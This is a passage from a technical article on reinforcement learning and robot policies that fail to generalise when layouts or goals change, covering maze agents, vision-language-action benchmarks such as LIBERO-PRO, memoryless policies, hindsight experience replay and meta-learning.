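For stage 5, Dhiman and colleagues trained agents on up to 1,000 mazes and tested them on 100 unseen ones. Average reward rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, but did not rise significantly further with 500 or 1,000. Neither measure showed any sign that the agents were using what they had seen of the maze. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned a general way of exploring, and that 100 mazes were varied enough to teach it.

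The agents did no better on this score when tested in ten of their 1,000 training mazes, so memorisation can't explain the result. Varying the maze had stopped the agents from memorising it, but with this algorithm they did not learn to map a maze during an episode instead.

Results were similar in two very simple test mazes, each with two routes to the goal. In a square loop, agents trained on 1,000 mazes took the shorter route 50.4% of the time and tended to set off in the direction they were facing. In the other maze, where the choice did not depend on the initial direction, they took the shorter route 42.6% of the time, but with a spread of 35.1 points this is weak evidence by itself.

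### Blind agents in one house and in many

Later agents did learn to use the layout of unfamiliar buildings. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without cameras in virtual replicas of real houses. Each agent received only its position, its heading and the coordinates of its goal. The researchers measured success and a path-efficiency score called SPL. A successful trip scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, and a failed trip scores 0. SPL is the average of these scores, given here out of 100.

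The main agents trained in 483 scenes for about 2 billion steps. Their coordinates were measured from where each episode started, so the same coordinates referred to a different place each time. In houses not used in training, they reached the goal 95.1% of the time, with an SPL of 62.9. They stayed close to a wall for most of each trip, which makes sense because they could only detect obstacles by bumping into them.

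Agents without memory almost never succeeded. When the researchers copied one agent's memory into a second agent at the end of a trip, the second agent took shortcuts that the first had missed. Dhiman and colleagues' negative result therefore doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general, although these agents had an easier problem because they were given the goal's coordinates.

In a control experiment, Wijmans and colleagues trained the same kind of agent in a single house, with coordinates fixed to the building, and repeated this in three houses. The agents learned the shortest routes, with an average SPL of 99, and did not follow walls. They succeeded on 100% of trips in their training houses and 0% in new ones.

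The agents had memorised the house rather than a goal, since the goal varied in this experiment and they could observe its coordinates. The control changed both the number of houses and the coordinate system, so it can't show how much each contributed. The two probably work together, because fixed coordinates let a blind agent know which part of a familiar house it is in.

An SPL of 99 in a familiar house is not directly comparable with one of 62.9 in unfamiliar houses, but the difference clearly arises because the specialist never has to discover where the walls are. This is an advantage for a robot that will only operate in one building.

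### Robot arms that reach for the old place

Recent evidence on fixed layouts comes mostly from *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Most VLAs are trained to imitate the actions in human demonstrations, without any reward. Their failures are therefore evidence of how a fixed layout affects a learned policy, but only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

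A popular benchmark for these models is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's tests use the same tasks, objects and instructions as the training data, and that only the starting positions differ, by too little to see. Their new version changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings.

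OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 had all scored above 90% on the original benchmark. When Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' positions, OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0.0%. The newer π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks.

The models' failures suggest that they were replaying familiar movements. When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot. The arm also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

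Changing an object's colour or the wording of an instruction reduced performance much less. This small drop is weak evidence of understanding, because a policy that replays its training movements will pass both tests.

The scores for changed tasks are also close to zero, but they may be less reliable. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) found that the benchmark's usual software takes the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the task changes. A model may therefore have received the old instruction while being scored on the new goal. The paper cites an independent re-evaluation, from an online discussion thread, in which π0.5's score rose from 4% to 26% once it received the right instruction. The position test keeps the original instruction, so this problem doesn't affect it.

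*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a second benchmark, reports smaller drops. It tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 77.1% when the object layout changed. But this category includes both moving the target and adding irrelevant objects. Several models coped well with the extra objects and did much worse when the target moved.

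Newer models have not removed the weakness. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists scores on the changed layouts of 75.1% for two models published in 2026 and 74.2% for OpenVLA-OFT. On the harsher LIBERO-PRO tests, the policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) succeeded 93.00% of the time when instructions were reworded but 18.05% of the time when objects were moved.

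Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, studied where the arm goes when it fails by swapping the requested object with another and recording where the gripper first closed. Five of six models almost always closed it where the requested object had been, and where the other object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 trials.

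They then kept the scene unchanged and requested a different object. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, still went to the location from the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in training. The first group used the scene to choose a memorised location, while the second used the instruction. Either cue was enough during training because both predicted where the object would be.

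π0.5 had not lost the ability to find an object by name. The instruction can influence its actions through two routes, one that passes through the image and one that bypasses it. Zhang and colleagues blocked each in turn, using a stricter count by which the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Without the image route, it never did. Without the direct route, it did so in 64 trials.

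So the model was already using the image to some extent, but a memorised direct route from the object's name to its old place usually overrode the image route. In the original layouts, the model reached the object in 199 of 200 trials even without the direct route. Both routes led to the same place in those layouts, so ordinary test scores could not reveal the conflict. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised task success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining.

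### How far varied layouts repair the problem

Singh and Kanjilal blame the demonstrations. LIBERO provides 50 for each task, almost all in the same layout, so a policy has no reason to separate what an object is from where it stands. They generated new demonstrations from the old ones by cutting each into segments, such as approaching or grasping, and linking each segment to one object. They then moved the object and carried the arm's motion along with it:

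T̃_gripper = T̃_object · (T_object)⁻¹ · T_gripper

Each T stands for a position and orientation, and the tilde marks the new scene. The formula preserves the gripper's movement relative to the object, whatever the object's position and orientation. The researchers re-ran every new trajectory in simulation and trained on the 132,610 that completed the task. They also added a vision component that gives the policy a list of objects and their positions.

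The table gives average success rates on LIBERO-PRO. RageVLA is the smaller of the two models they trained. The figures for the other models come from the benchmark's leaderboard, so the caution about changed tasks applies to the last column.

| Model | All changes | Appearance or wording | Position or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 52% | 95% | 0% |
| π0 | 44% | 90% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 53% | 96% | 11% |
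| RageVLA | 72% | 83% | 55% |

The overall average is misleading because OpenVLA scores 52% without completing any of the tests in which the position or the task changes. RageVLA's success with moved objects ranged from 36% to 94% across the four groups of tasks, so it fixes much of the problem but not all of it. It scored 96% on the original benchmark, slightly below the best models.

It fell furthest behind π0.5 on the longer tasks when appearance changed, scoring 45% against π0.5's 92%. Singh and Kanjilal think it scored low because they had varied the layout, surroundings and wording, but not the objects' colours or textures.

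To check whether the policy uses the positions it receives, they also shuffled the positions in the object list and left the camera images unchanged. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5% even in the original layouts, where a replayed movement would have worked. When they moved the target by 28 cm along one axis of the table, RageVLA still succeeded 86.5% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 10.5% of the time. Along the other axis, the figures were 49.5% and 7%.

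These results come from a single training run in simulation, and the simulator supplied the labels for training the vision component. Singh and Kanjilal argue that the varied data and the position input each depend on the other, because a policy has no use for an object's position if the object never moves. This is consistent with the algebra for a constant goal, but they did not measure the effect of either change alone.

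### Reinforcement learning from one demonstration

Reinforcement learning does not by itself make a policy generalise to changed layouts. RIPT-VLA, one of the models in Fei and colleagues' comparison, was trained partly with reinforcement learning. It scored 97.5% on the original tasks and 76.5% on changed layouts, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT.

Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, fine-tuned the robot policy π0.5 on one demonstration of a task and then froze it. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small second network to adjust π0.5's actions, with a penalty for every step until the robot completed the task. This raised average success over ten LIBERO tasks from 33.5% to 91.2%.

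The improved policies still succeeded 90.2% of the time when instructions were reworded. But on the five tasks where the researchers swapped the positions of two objects, success fell from 88.7% to 0.0%. Some of this drop may be because the tasks became harder, since a swap can require the arm to approach from a new direction or handle the objects in a different order.

Smaller displacements are a cleaner test. The researchers moved the target objects by up to a set distance and rotated them slightly in three tasks.

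| Maximum displacement | One demonstration, imitation only | One demonstration plus reinforcement learning | 50 demonstrations, imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 10.4% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
| 10 cm | 6.4% | 35.6% | 63.3% |
| 20 cm | 2.2% | 14.2% | 24.7% |

With the objects in their usual places, the policies that reinforcement learning had improved averaged about 86% success on these three tasks. Shifting the objects by up to 10 cm cut that success rate by more than half, although reinforcement learning still helped at every distance. Policies that had only imitated 50 human demonstrations held up better on average.

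Kowshik and colleagues found that successful runs by the improved policy covered a narrow region around the original demonstration, while the human demonstrations spread much more widely. Another possible explanation was that the small second network was too limited to generalise, so they trained the full π0.5 model on 50 successful runs by the improved policy. This model coped even less well with moved objects, which suggests that the narrow range of experience was the cause.

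They then continued reinforcement learning on two of the tasks while gradually widening the range of object positions, without adding demonstrations. With objects shifted by up to 10 cm, success at putting two coffee pots on a stove rose from 22.7% to 75.3%, close to the 76.0% of the policy trained on 50 demonstrations. Success at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket rose only from 14.0% to 28.7%, compared with 68.7% for the policy trained on 50 demonstrations.

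## Goals the agent cannot observe

The robot arms' cameras showed the object's new position, even though the arms reached for the old one. In version (c) of the grid, the goal also moves between episodes, but the agent observes only its own coordinates. In the centre cell, it should go up if the goal is above it and left if the goal is to its left. Its observation is the same in both cases, so a memoryless policy must use the same action probabilities for both.

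How much this reduces performance depends on the layout. The 5×5 grid is fairly easy, because one arrow per cell can form a loop through 24 of the 25 cells. In 20 moves, an agent on the loop visits 20 of the 24 cells where the goal could be, so it succeeds in 5/6 of episodes. No agent that has to search can do better within the time limit. However, training may never produce the loop, since all 24 arrows have to fit together. A corridor is harder, because a full search has to cross the same cells in both directions.

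### A corridor with two possible goals

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a row of 11 cells. The goal is equally likely to be at the left or right end, 5 steps away. The agent sees only its own position, and the episode continues if it reaches the wrong end.

An agent that can see the goal needs 5 steps to reach it. If the goal is hidden, an agent with memory can walk to one end and then, if necessary, to the other. This takes 5 steps half the time and 5 + 10 = 15 steps otherwise, for an average of 10.

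A deterministic memoryless policy always takes the same action in a given cell. Suppose it moves right from the middle cell and from every cell between there and the right end. If the goal is on the right, the agent reaches it in 5 steps. If it isn't, the policy can turn the agent back at the end cell, but it moves right again from the next cell, so the agent goes back and forth between the last two cells forever. The agent succeeds half the time, and its average number of steps is infinite.

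Random moves get the agent out of this trap, slowly. Suppose it goes left or right with equal probability and turns back at the ends. Such a walk takes 5 × 5 = 25 steps on average to reach one end or the other. Half the time this is the wrong end, and crossing the whole corridor from there takes another 10² = 100 steps on average. The total is

25 + ½ × 100 = 75

The best memoryless policy moves outwards with a probability of about 53% in each cell, and still needs about 72 steps on average. The disadvantage of having no memory grows with distance. If the ends are L steps away, the even random walk takes an average of 3L² steps and the agent with memory takes 2L, so when L is 50 they take 7,500 and 100 steps respectively.

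| Agent | Average steps | Success within 20 moves | Return with γ = 0.9 and no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the goal | 5 | 100% | 0.66 |
| Has memory | 10 | 100% | 0.44 |
| Memoryless, always heads right | Infinite | 50% | 0.33 |
| Memoryless, random walk | 75 | 26% | 0.11 |

The designer's scoring rule determines which memoryless policy training favours. With a discount factor of 0.9 or a limit of 20 moves, always heading for one end scores higher than a random walk. Left and right have the same average return, so chance early in training determines which one the agent learns, and the success rate then stays at 50% however long training continues. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and there is no limit or discount, the random walk scores higher, because always heading for one end has an infinite expected penalty.

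### Values that average over goals

Algorithms that learn values have the same difficulty in another form. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, define the value of an observation X under a policy π as

V(X) = Σₛ P(s|X) V(s)

The sum is over the true states s that the agent could be in when it observes X. P(s|X) is the long-run proportion of those observations in which the true state is s, when the agent follows π. In the corridor, a true state is a position together with a goal, so the value of a position is an average over the two goals.

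This average gives more weight to episodes in which the agent visits the cell more often. Suppose the agent always heads right, turns back at the right-hand end and has 20 moves. If the goal is on the right, the agent passes the cell next to that end once and then succeeds. If the goal is on the left, it visits that cell eight times and earns nothing. With γ = 1, the average over all visits is 1/9, although the goal is one step away in half of all episodes.

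A different policy would produce different weights. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, conclude that an agent in such an environment can evaluate a policy only while following it. This is a problem for Q-learning, the basis of DQN, because it tries to learn the values of the best policy while the agent follows another. Singh and colleagues also show that algorithms that update each value from the next one generally don't reach even the average defined above.

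Errors can spread from ambiguous cells to cells the agent can identify. Crook and Hayes (2003), in *Learning in a State of Confusion*, explain this with a row of cells numbered 0 to 6 and a goal to the right of cell 6. The agent sees only the walls around it, and cells 2 and 5 look the same. Going right is correct everywhere, so a perfect memoryless policy exists. But Q-learning stores one value for cells 2 and 5. Cell 3 is next to cell 2 and two steps from cell 5, so going left from there looks like the quicker way to that shared value.

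The agent may then shuttle between cells 2 and 3 until the shared value has fallen far enough for moving right to look better. When it next reaches the goal, the shared value rises, and an exploratory step to the left can bring the mistake back. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore note in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, that Q-learning can handle small departures from the Markov property but that simple environments can make it oscillate.

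### Mazes with places that look alike

In the classical experiments on memoryless policies, the goal was usually fixed, but the agent couldn't tell its own position. This causes the same difficulty as a hidden goal, because the agent gets the same observation in situations that need different actions.

An agent's return can fall sharply if it cannot tell two states apart. In an example from Singh and colleagues, action A gives a reward of R in the first state and moves the agent to the second, where action B gives R and moves it back. The wrong action in either state gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that can tell the states apart gets a return of 10. If it cannot, a deterministic memoryless policy gets at best 1 − 9 = −8, since it receives 1 once and then −1 at every later step. Choosing at random gives an average return of 0. These differences grow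 without limit as R increases. Alternating A and B would give a return of at least 8, but the agent would have to remember its last action.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent going from an office to a printer. It may end up in either of two places that look like the same hall but require opposite moves. Every deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average. The best random memoryless policy goes east in the hall with probability 2 − √2, about 0.59, and west otherwise. Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

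How well a memoryless policy works can depend on the layout of the environment. Baisero's lecture slides, *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)*, compare two small mazes from Littman's work in which the agent sees only the 3×3 block of cells around it. In the maze Littman adapted from Richard Sutton, a memoryless policy can reach the goal from everywhere. In the one from Andrew McCallum, a deterministic memoryless policy fails to reach the goal from one side. Random choices get the agent there from both sides but waste steps, and memory solves the problem. McCallum, in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, adds that where many places look alike, a random policy degenerates into a random walk, and that wrong moves may be dangerous as well as slow.

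In Sutton's maze, an agent without memory loses little by not knowing its position. Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, report that the best memoryless policy takes a total of 416 steps from all 46 possible starts, compared with 404 for an agent that knows its position. They argue that the discouraging theoretical results describe the worst case, and that many well-designed engineering problems may have good memoryless policies.

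An algorithm still has to find the policy. Crook and Hayes ran Q-learning and a similar algorithm, Sarsa, 100 times each in Sutton's maze. When the agent saw its coordinates, both soon learned the shortest routes. When it saw only the eight surrounding squares, policies kept switching between reaching the goal from every start and failing from some. After a million steps, 19 of the Q-learning policies and 36 of the Sarsa policies still failed from some starts, and none of the others had matched the 416 steps.

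Versions with *eligibility traces* did much better. A trace is a fading record of recent observations and actions. It lets a reward change the values of earlier actions directly, instead of passing through the value of each observation in between. With traces, Sarsa converged on or near the best memoryless policy in fewer than 100,000 steps.

Traces can't help if every memoryless policy is poor. Loch and Singh also tested a 4×3 maze in which the agent sees only whether there is a wall on its left or right. They checked all 4,096 deterministic memoryless policies, and the best earned 0.024 per step. When the agent could also use its previous observation, it earned 0.112.

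### Goals the agent can find in time

A designer may hide the goal deliberately. If the agent can find it within the episode, the task is a search problem. For example, Dhiman and colleagues' agents searched a familiar maze for a randomly placed goal and then returned to it faster.

In the *T-maze*, a standard test of memory, an agent knows where the goal is only if it remembers an earlier signal. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a signal in the first cell shows whether the reward is up or down at the far end of a hallway, then disappears. The correct turn earns 4 and the wrong one earns −0.1. Before discounting, an agent that remembers the signal earns 4, while one that forgets it can only guess and averages (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95.

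If the designer removes the signal, no agent can average more than 1.95, with or without memory. The reward reveals the answer only after the agent has made its one choice. More training doesn't help here, though it might if the agent were uncertain because it had seen too few instances. The designer has to change the task, for example by showing the goal or adding a clue.

A time limit can have the same effect. In the corridor, an agent with memory finds every goal if it has at least 15 moves. With 5 to 14 moves, it can check only one end, and its success rate drops to 50%. A designer who shortens episodes to speed up training could therefore make success in a solvable search task depend on chance, without changing the observations.

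Even when an agent can discover its goal, learning how to do so can be very hard. Baisero's slides include the Heaven/Hell problem, in which the agent must choose between a good exit and a bad one that it can't tell apart. A priest elsewhere in the maze can reveal which is which. The best plan is to go to the priest, remember the answer and then leave by the good exit. This plan is easy to carry out but hard to learn, because the detour takes time and only helps if the agent already knows how to use the answer.

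The agent may need very little memory. Peshkin and colleagues describe a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point but can't see whether it is loaded. Between the two points, it must move in opposite directions on identical observations, and one bit of memory is enough to choose correctly. The distance over which the agent must remember can matter more than the amount. Eberhard reports that in the T-maze, the difficulty of learning from a fixed window of recent observations grows exponentially with the length of the hallway, but only polynomially when the agent uses a fading trace of past observations.

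### Training with and without the missing information

An agent may score poorly because it lacks information or because it has learned badly from the information it has. To distinguish these causes, Tao and colleagues propose training one agent on the partial observations and another on more complete information about the state, keeping the algorithm, network size and other settings as similar as possible. If the second agent does clearly better, they call the environment *memory improvable*. The two scores then give a floor and a ceiling for a third agent, which receives the partial observations but has memory.

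Tao and colleagues built a benchmark suite, POBAX, from environments that pass this test. It includes the T-maze and two grid mazes with random starts and goals, where the agent sees only a 3×2 patch in front of it. Over 30 runs per environment, three learning methods with memory all scored between the floor and the ceiling. Tao and colleagues left out a third grid maze as too difficult. Its rewards were rare and it was hard to explore, so failure there would have been weak evidence about memory.

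A fair ceiling for an agent's performance depends on what the agent can observe. In the game Battleship, an agent that sees the ships can sink all four in 14 shots, one for each cell they occupy. An agent that has to search can't expect to match that, even if it remembers every earlier hit and miss. Tao and colleagues therefore used the calculated average of an ideal player who doesn't see the ships as their Battleship ceiling. Likewise, the fair target in the corridor is 10 steps rather than 5.

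A gap between the first two agents shows that the missing information is valuable, but doesn't guarantee that memory would help. In the T-maze without its signal, the agent with full information earns 4 and the other earns 1.95, but there is nothing to remember. To check whether the agent could obtain the information in time, the designer can ask what a player with perfect recall would know when choosing.

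The absence of a performance gap between agents with full and partial information can also mislead. Tao and colleagues tested agents on a popular set of simulated robots, giving some agents only the robots' positions or only their velocities. More often than not, a recurrent agent with partial information beat a memoryless agent with full information, for instance on Ant and Walker when the recurrent agent saw only positions. Lack of information can't explain this result, because the losing agent had more. The two agents also had different types of network, which Tao and colleagues conclude strongly affected performance.

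Wider networks also improved performance on Walker with velocities only, and running 256 copies of the environment in parallel instead of 64 improved it in one of the grid mazes. Tao and colleagues therefore fix such settings for each environment before they compare agents. In one navigation task, where a rover has to pick out good rocks, they gave the better-informed agent a recurrent network too, because it learned better with one even though it didn't need memory.

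## Telling the agent its goal, or letting it find out

The remedy for a hidden goal depends on where the agent could get the information. If the designer knows the goal at the start of the episode, the simplest solution is to include it in the observation. If the agent sees the goal only briefly, it needs memory. If only the reward reveals the goal, the designer can keep the same goal for several episodes, so that the agent can use what it discovers in one episode in the next.

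### The goal as an input

Adding the goal's coordinates to the observation turns version (c) of the grid into version (d). The agent can then learn a goal-conditioned policy π(a|s, g), which gives the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. The corresponding value function V(s, g) is the expected return from s for that goal. In the open grid the best possible value is still 0.9^(d − 1), but d is now the distance from s to g.

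Schaul et al. (2015) introduced networks that estimate V(s, g), the value of state s when the goal is g, for many goals in *Universal Value Function Approximators*. One part of the network maps the state to a vector φ(s), another maps the goal to a vector ψ(g), and a simple function such as the dot product φ(s)·ψ(g) combines them. The network can therefore estimate a state's value for a goal it was never paired with in training.

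How well this works depends on which goals are missing from training. In a small grid with deadly lava cells, Schaul and colleagues trained a network on a random half of the possible goals and got useful values for the other half. In a four-room grid, they trained on goals in three rooms and tested on goals in the fourth. The resulting policy scored 24%, on a scale where random moves score 0% and the best policy scores 100%. In both experiments the network learned from correct values that the researchers supplied, so an agent learning by trial and error might do worse.

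If training uses only one goal, ψ(g) is constant, and the network reduces to an ordinary value function. The network can learn to use the goal only if the goal varies during training.

The designer also has to decide how to describe the goal. Absolute coordinates give its place on the map, while relative coordinates give its offset from the agent, such as three cells right and two up. In the open grid only the offset matters. The 600 start–goal pairs of version (d) have 80 different offsets, so relative coordinates leave the agent much less to learn.

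Relative coordinates also vary when the goal is fixed. If an agent sees only the offset and trains in version (b), where the goal is always in the top-right corner, it encounters the 24 offsets that point up, right or both. These cover 200 of the 600 pairs in version (d), whereas a policy that always heads for the corner solves at most 100. But the agent has never had to go down or left, so its training doesn't determine what it does in the other 400 pairs.

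Offsets alone aren't enough if there are walls, because the right detour depends on where the agent is. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated robot arm's policy the gripper's absolute position, the object's position relative to the gripper, and the target's position relative to the object. Relative coordinates also don't replace varied training. The racing drones received the next gate's relative position but still learned only one track.

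### Learning from goals the agent missed

An agent that can see its goal may still almost never reach it early in training. If it is rewarded only for reaching the goal, nearly every early episode scores equally badly. Andrychowicz and colleagues designed hindsight experience replay to learn from these failures.

1. Draw a start state and a goal g, and run an episode with g as an input to the policy.
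2. Store every step in the replay buffer as (s, g, a, r, s′), where s′ is the next state.
3. Pick a state the agent did reach, such as the last one, and treat it as the goal g′.
4. Recompute the reward for each step as if g′ had been the goal, and store a second copy, (s, g′, a, r′, s′).
5. Train on a random mixture of originals and copies.

The copies are usable because the goal influences what the agent does but has no effect on how the world responds.

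An example episode in version (d) has a limit of four moves to keep it short. Cells are written as (column, row), counting from the bottom left. The agent starts at (2, 1), its goal is (4, 3), and it ends at (2, 3).

| Move | From | To | Reward for the original goal (4, 3) | Reward for the new goal (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Up | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | 0 | 0 |
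| Left | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Up | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | 0 | 1 |

The original episode contains no reward. In the relabelled copy, where the goal is (2, 3), going up from (2, 2) earns 1. With γ = 0.9, the three earlier moves are worth 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, counting back from the last move.

The agent took a detour when two moves up would have been enough, but it doesn't have to repeat that detour. If another relabelled step shows that going up from (2, 1) leads to (2, 2), Q-learning gives that move a value of 0.9 and ranks it above going right, which is worth 0.73. If the agent receives the goal as an offset, what it learned from the last move also applies wherever the goal is one cell above the agent.

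Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested hindsight replay on a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target row. DQN alone could solve the problem only up to n = 13 (8,192 possible rows). With hindsight replay, DQN easily solved it up to n = 50 (about 10¹⁵ rows). Better exploration wouldn't have been enough for DQN alone to do the same, because no agent can visit more than a tiny fraction of that many states.

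"Hindsight Experience Replay" trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The standard algorithm learned none of the three tasks, but it learned all of them almost perfectly when past attempts were also relabelled with new goals. The best new goals were states that the agent reached later in the same episode. Adding too many relabelled copies hurt performance because they left too little of the original data in the mixture.

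Relabelling helped even when the real goal was the same in every episode, but the arm learned faster when the real goal varied. Andrychowicz and colleagues advise training on several goals even if only one matters. A designer who fixes the goal to make learning easier may therefore slow it down.

### Where relabelling fails

Hindsight replay needs a rule for determining which goal a given state satisfies, a reward the designer can recompute for any goal, and an *off-policy* learning algorithm. Such an algorithm can learn from actions chosen by a different policy or, here, for a different goal. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) extended the idea to policy-gradient methods, which normally learn from the current policy's own behaviour. In its bit-flipping experiments, goal-conditioned learners without hindsight also found excellent policies with 8 bits. Hindsight gave stable and efficient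 learning with 16 bits, where chance successes are much rarer.

Relabelling doesn't help in version (c), because the policy has no goal input. Relabelling also teaches the agent only about places it reaches. When every target was in the air, Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train the arm to lift the box until they started half the episodes with the box already in its grip. Training probably failed because random movements seldom lift a box, so nearly all the relabelled goals were on the table. The team later found that putting some targets on the table also worked.

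Random outcomes cause a less obvious error. Suppose a shortcut crosses a patch that stops a robot 75% of the time. The method can relabel an attempt with a goal on the far side only if the robot got across. The crossing therefore succeeds in every attempt relabelled this way, so the agent underestimates the risk. *USHER* (2022), which gives an example with such a patch, calls this survivorship bias.

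*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that hindsight replay can overestimate the value of some actions when outcomes are random, but does not have this bias in deterministic environments. *USHER* corrects the bias by giving the value function two goals and relabelling only the one that determines the reward. In several environments with random outcomes, this counteracted the bias without slowing learning.

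### Agents that choose their own goals

If a policy accepts any goal, the designer doesn't need to supply one for training. In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) used DQN with hindsight replay to train agents that chose observations as goals and practised reaching them, without receiving the environment's reward. The researchers then gave these agents the environment's real goal and compared them with an ordinary DQN agent trained on the reward.

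In Cliff Walking, a small deterministic grid, the self-directed agents found the best policy slightly sooner than the ordinary agent. They also learned to reach all 38 cells an agent can stand on (the other ten are cliff). In Frozen Lake, where the agent often slips sideways, most of the self-directed agents took two to three times as long as the ordinary agent to reach a similar reward, and neither kind reached the best possible score.

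Average success over all goals hid large swings in success on individual goals. In Frozen Lake and in a hill-climbing task, an agent could learn to reach a goal and then lose that ability later in training. The hill-climbing task is deterministic, so chance in the environment can't explain the swings there, and Åström and colleagues suspect forgetting or some other instability in training. A designer who intends to use one goal should therefore test that goal separately.

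The hill-climbing task also shows that a goal description can be too specific. The car only has to reach the top of a hill, at any speed, but each goal specified both a position and a velocity. A car that reached the top at a different speed therefore counted as a failure. Åström and colleagues are now working on goals that cover a range of values.

### Remembering a goal shown once

Sometimes the agent sees its goal at the start and then has to act without seeing it. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of games that each come in a fully visible and a partly hidden version with the same rules. In Navigator, the agent moves a cursor around a board to open a treasure while avoiding explosives. Each move carries a small penalty, and touching an explosive ends the game with a large one. In the partly hidden version, the agent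 sees the treasure and explosives only at the first step, and after that it sees only its own position.

Comparing the paired versions separates two effects. The *observability gap* is an agent's return in the full version minus its return in the hidden one. The *memory bias* is the return of an agent with memory minus that of a memoryless agent, both in the full version. Because the full version doesn't require memory, a negative bias means that adding memory made learning harder. The table gives returns averaged over five training runs at the easiest setting, and the two differences calculated from them.

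| Agent | Full version | Goal shown once | Observability gap | Memory bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.88 | −0.20 | 1.08 | – |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Linear recurrent unit (LRU) | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Transformer | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| Gated Delta Network | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.16 | −0.80 |
| Human players | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.00 | – |

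The memoryless agent performed very badly when the goal was hidden after the first step. Agents with recurrent networks (a GRU or an LRU) recovered a little more than half of the lost performance, even though the first observation contained everything they needed to remember about the board. Human players' scores did not drop at this setting. At the hardest setting, the human average with the goal hidden fell to 0.36, close to the recurrent agents' 0.38 and 0.40, but the human figure is rough because there were only five players and their scores varied widely.

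Of the trained agents in the table, the Gated Delta Network, another recurrent design, has the smallest gap, because it barely learned the game even when everything was visible. Like the generalisation gap, the observability gap is only informative alongside the returns. The two gaps may also need different fixes. In two other games, a larger memory tended to reduce the observability gap, but too many memory layers worsened the bias.

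Wang and colleagues also measured how much each past frame influenced an agent's value estimates. In the full versions, the agent needs only the current frame, yet frames from the first two thirds of the episode still substantially affected its estimates. Irrelevant events can therefore disturb later decisions. In a pole-balancing game, noise in a single frame could change the agent's choice of action 100 steps later.

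They did not report this noise test for Navigator, but the risk is greater when an agent sees its goal only once, because it can't look again to correct a damaged memory. Designers should usually keep the goal in the agent's view if they can, unless they want to test its memory.

### Finding a hidden goal and using it again

An agent that never sees the goal can still learn where it is from the reward. In version (c), the goal starts out equally likely to be in any of 24 cells. Each empty cell the agent enters rules out one possibility, so after ten of them each remaining cell has a probability of 1/14. Once the agent receives the reward, it knows where the goal is, but it can't use that knowledge because the episode ends and the next one has a new goal.

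Suppose the designer instead keeps the goal in place for a second episode. A perfect searcher finds the goal within 20 moves in 5/6 of first episodes. If it fails, only four cells remain unchecked, and it has time to check them all in the second episode. It therefore always succeeds in the second episode if it remembers the first.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains agents to find out their goal. A *trial* is a series of episodes with the same hidden task. A recurrent network receives each observation along with its previous action, the resulting reward and a signal that marks the end of an episode. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new trial begins. During a trial, the network adapts through its memory alone. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes its weights slowly over many trials to maximise the total reward per trial.

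Scoring the agent on the whole trial makes exploration worthwhile. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an agent has to explore the current environment as quickly as possible to earn high rewards in later episodes.

Duan and colleagues tested this in small three-dimensional mazes with a randomly placed target. They trained on 1,000 combinations of maze and target, with two episodes per trial, and tested on 1,000 new ones. Successful trips took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In 91.7% of the mazes, the second trip was no longer than the first. In larger mazes than those used in training, this figure fell to 71.4%.

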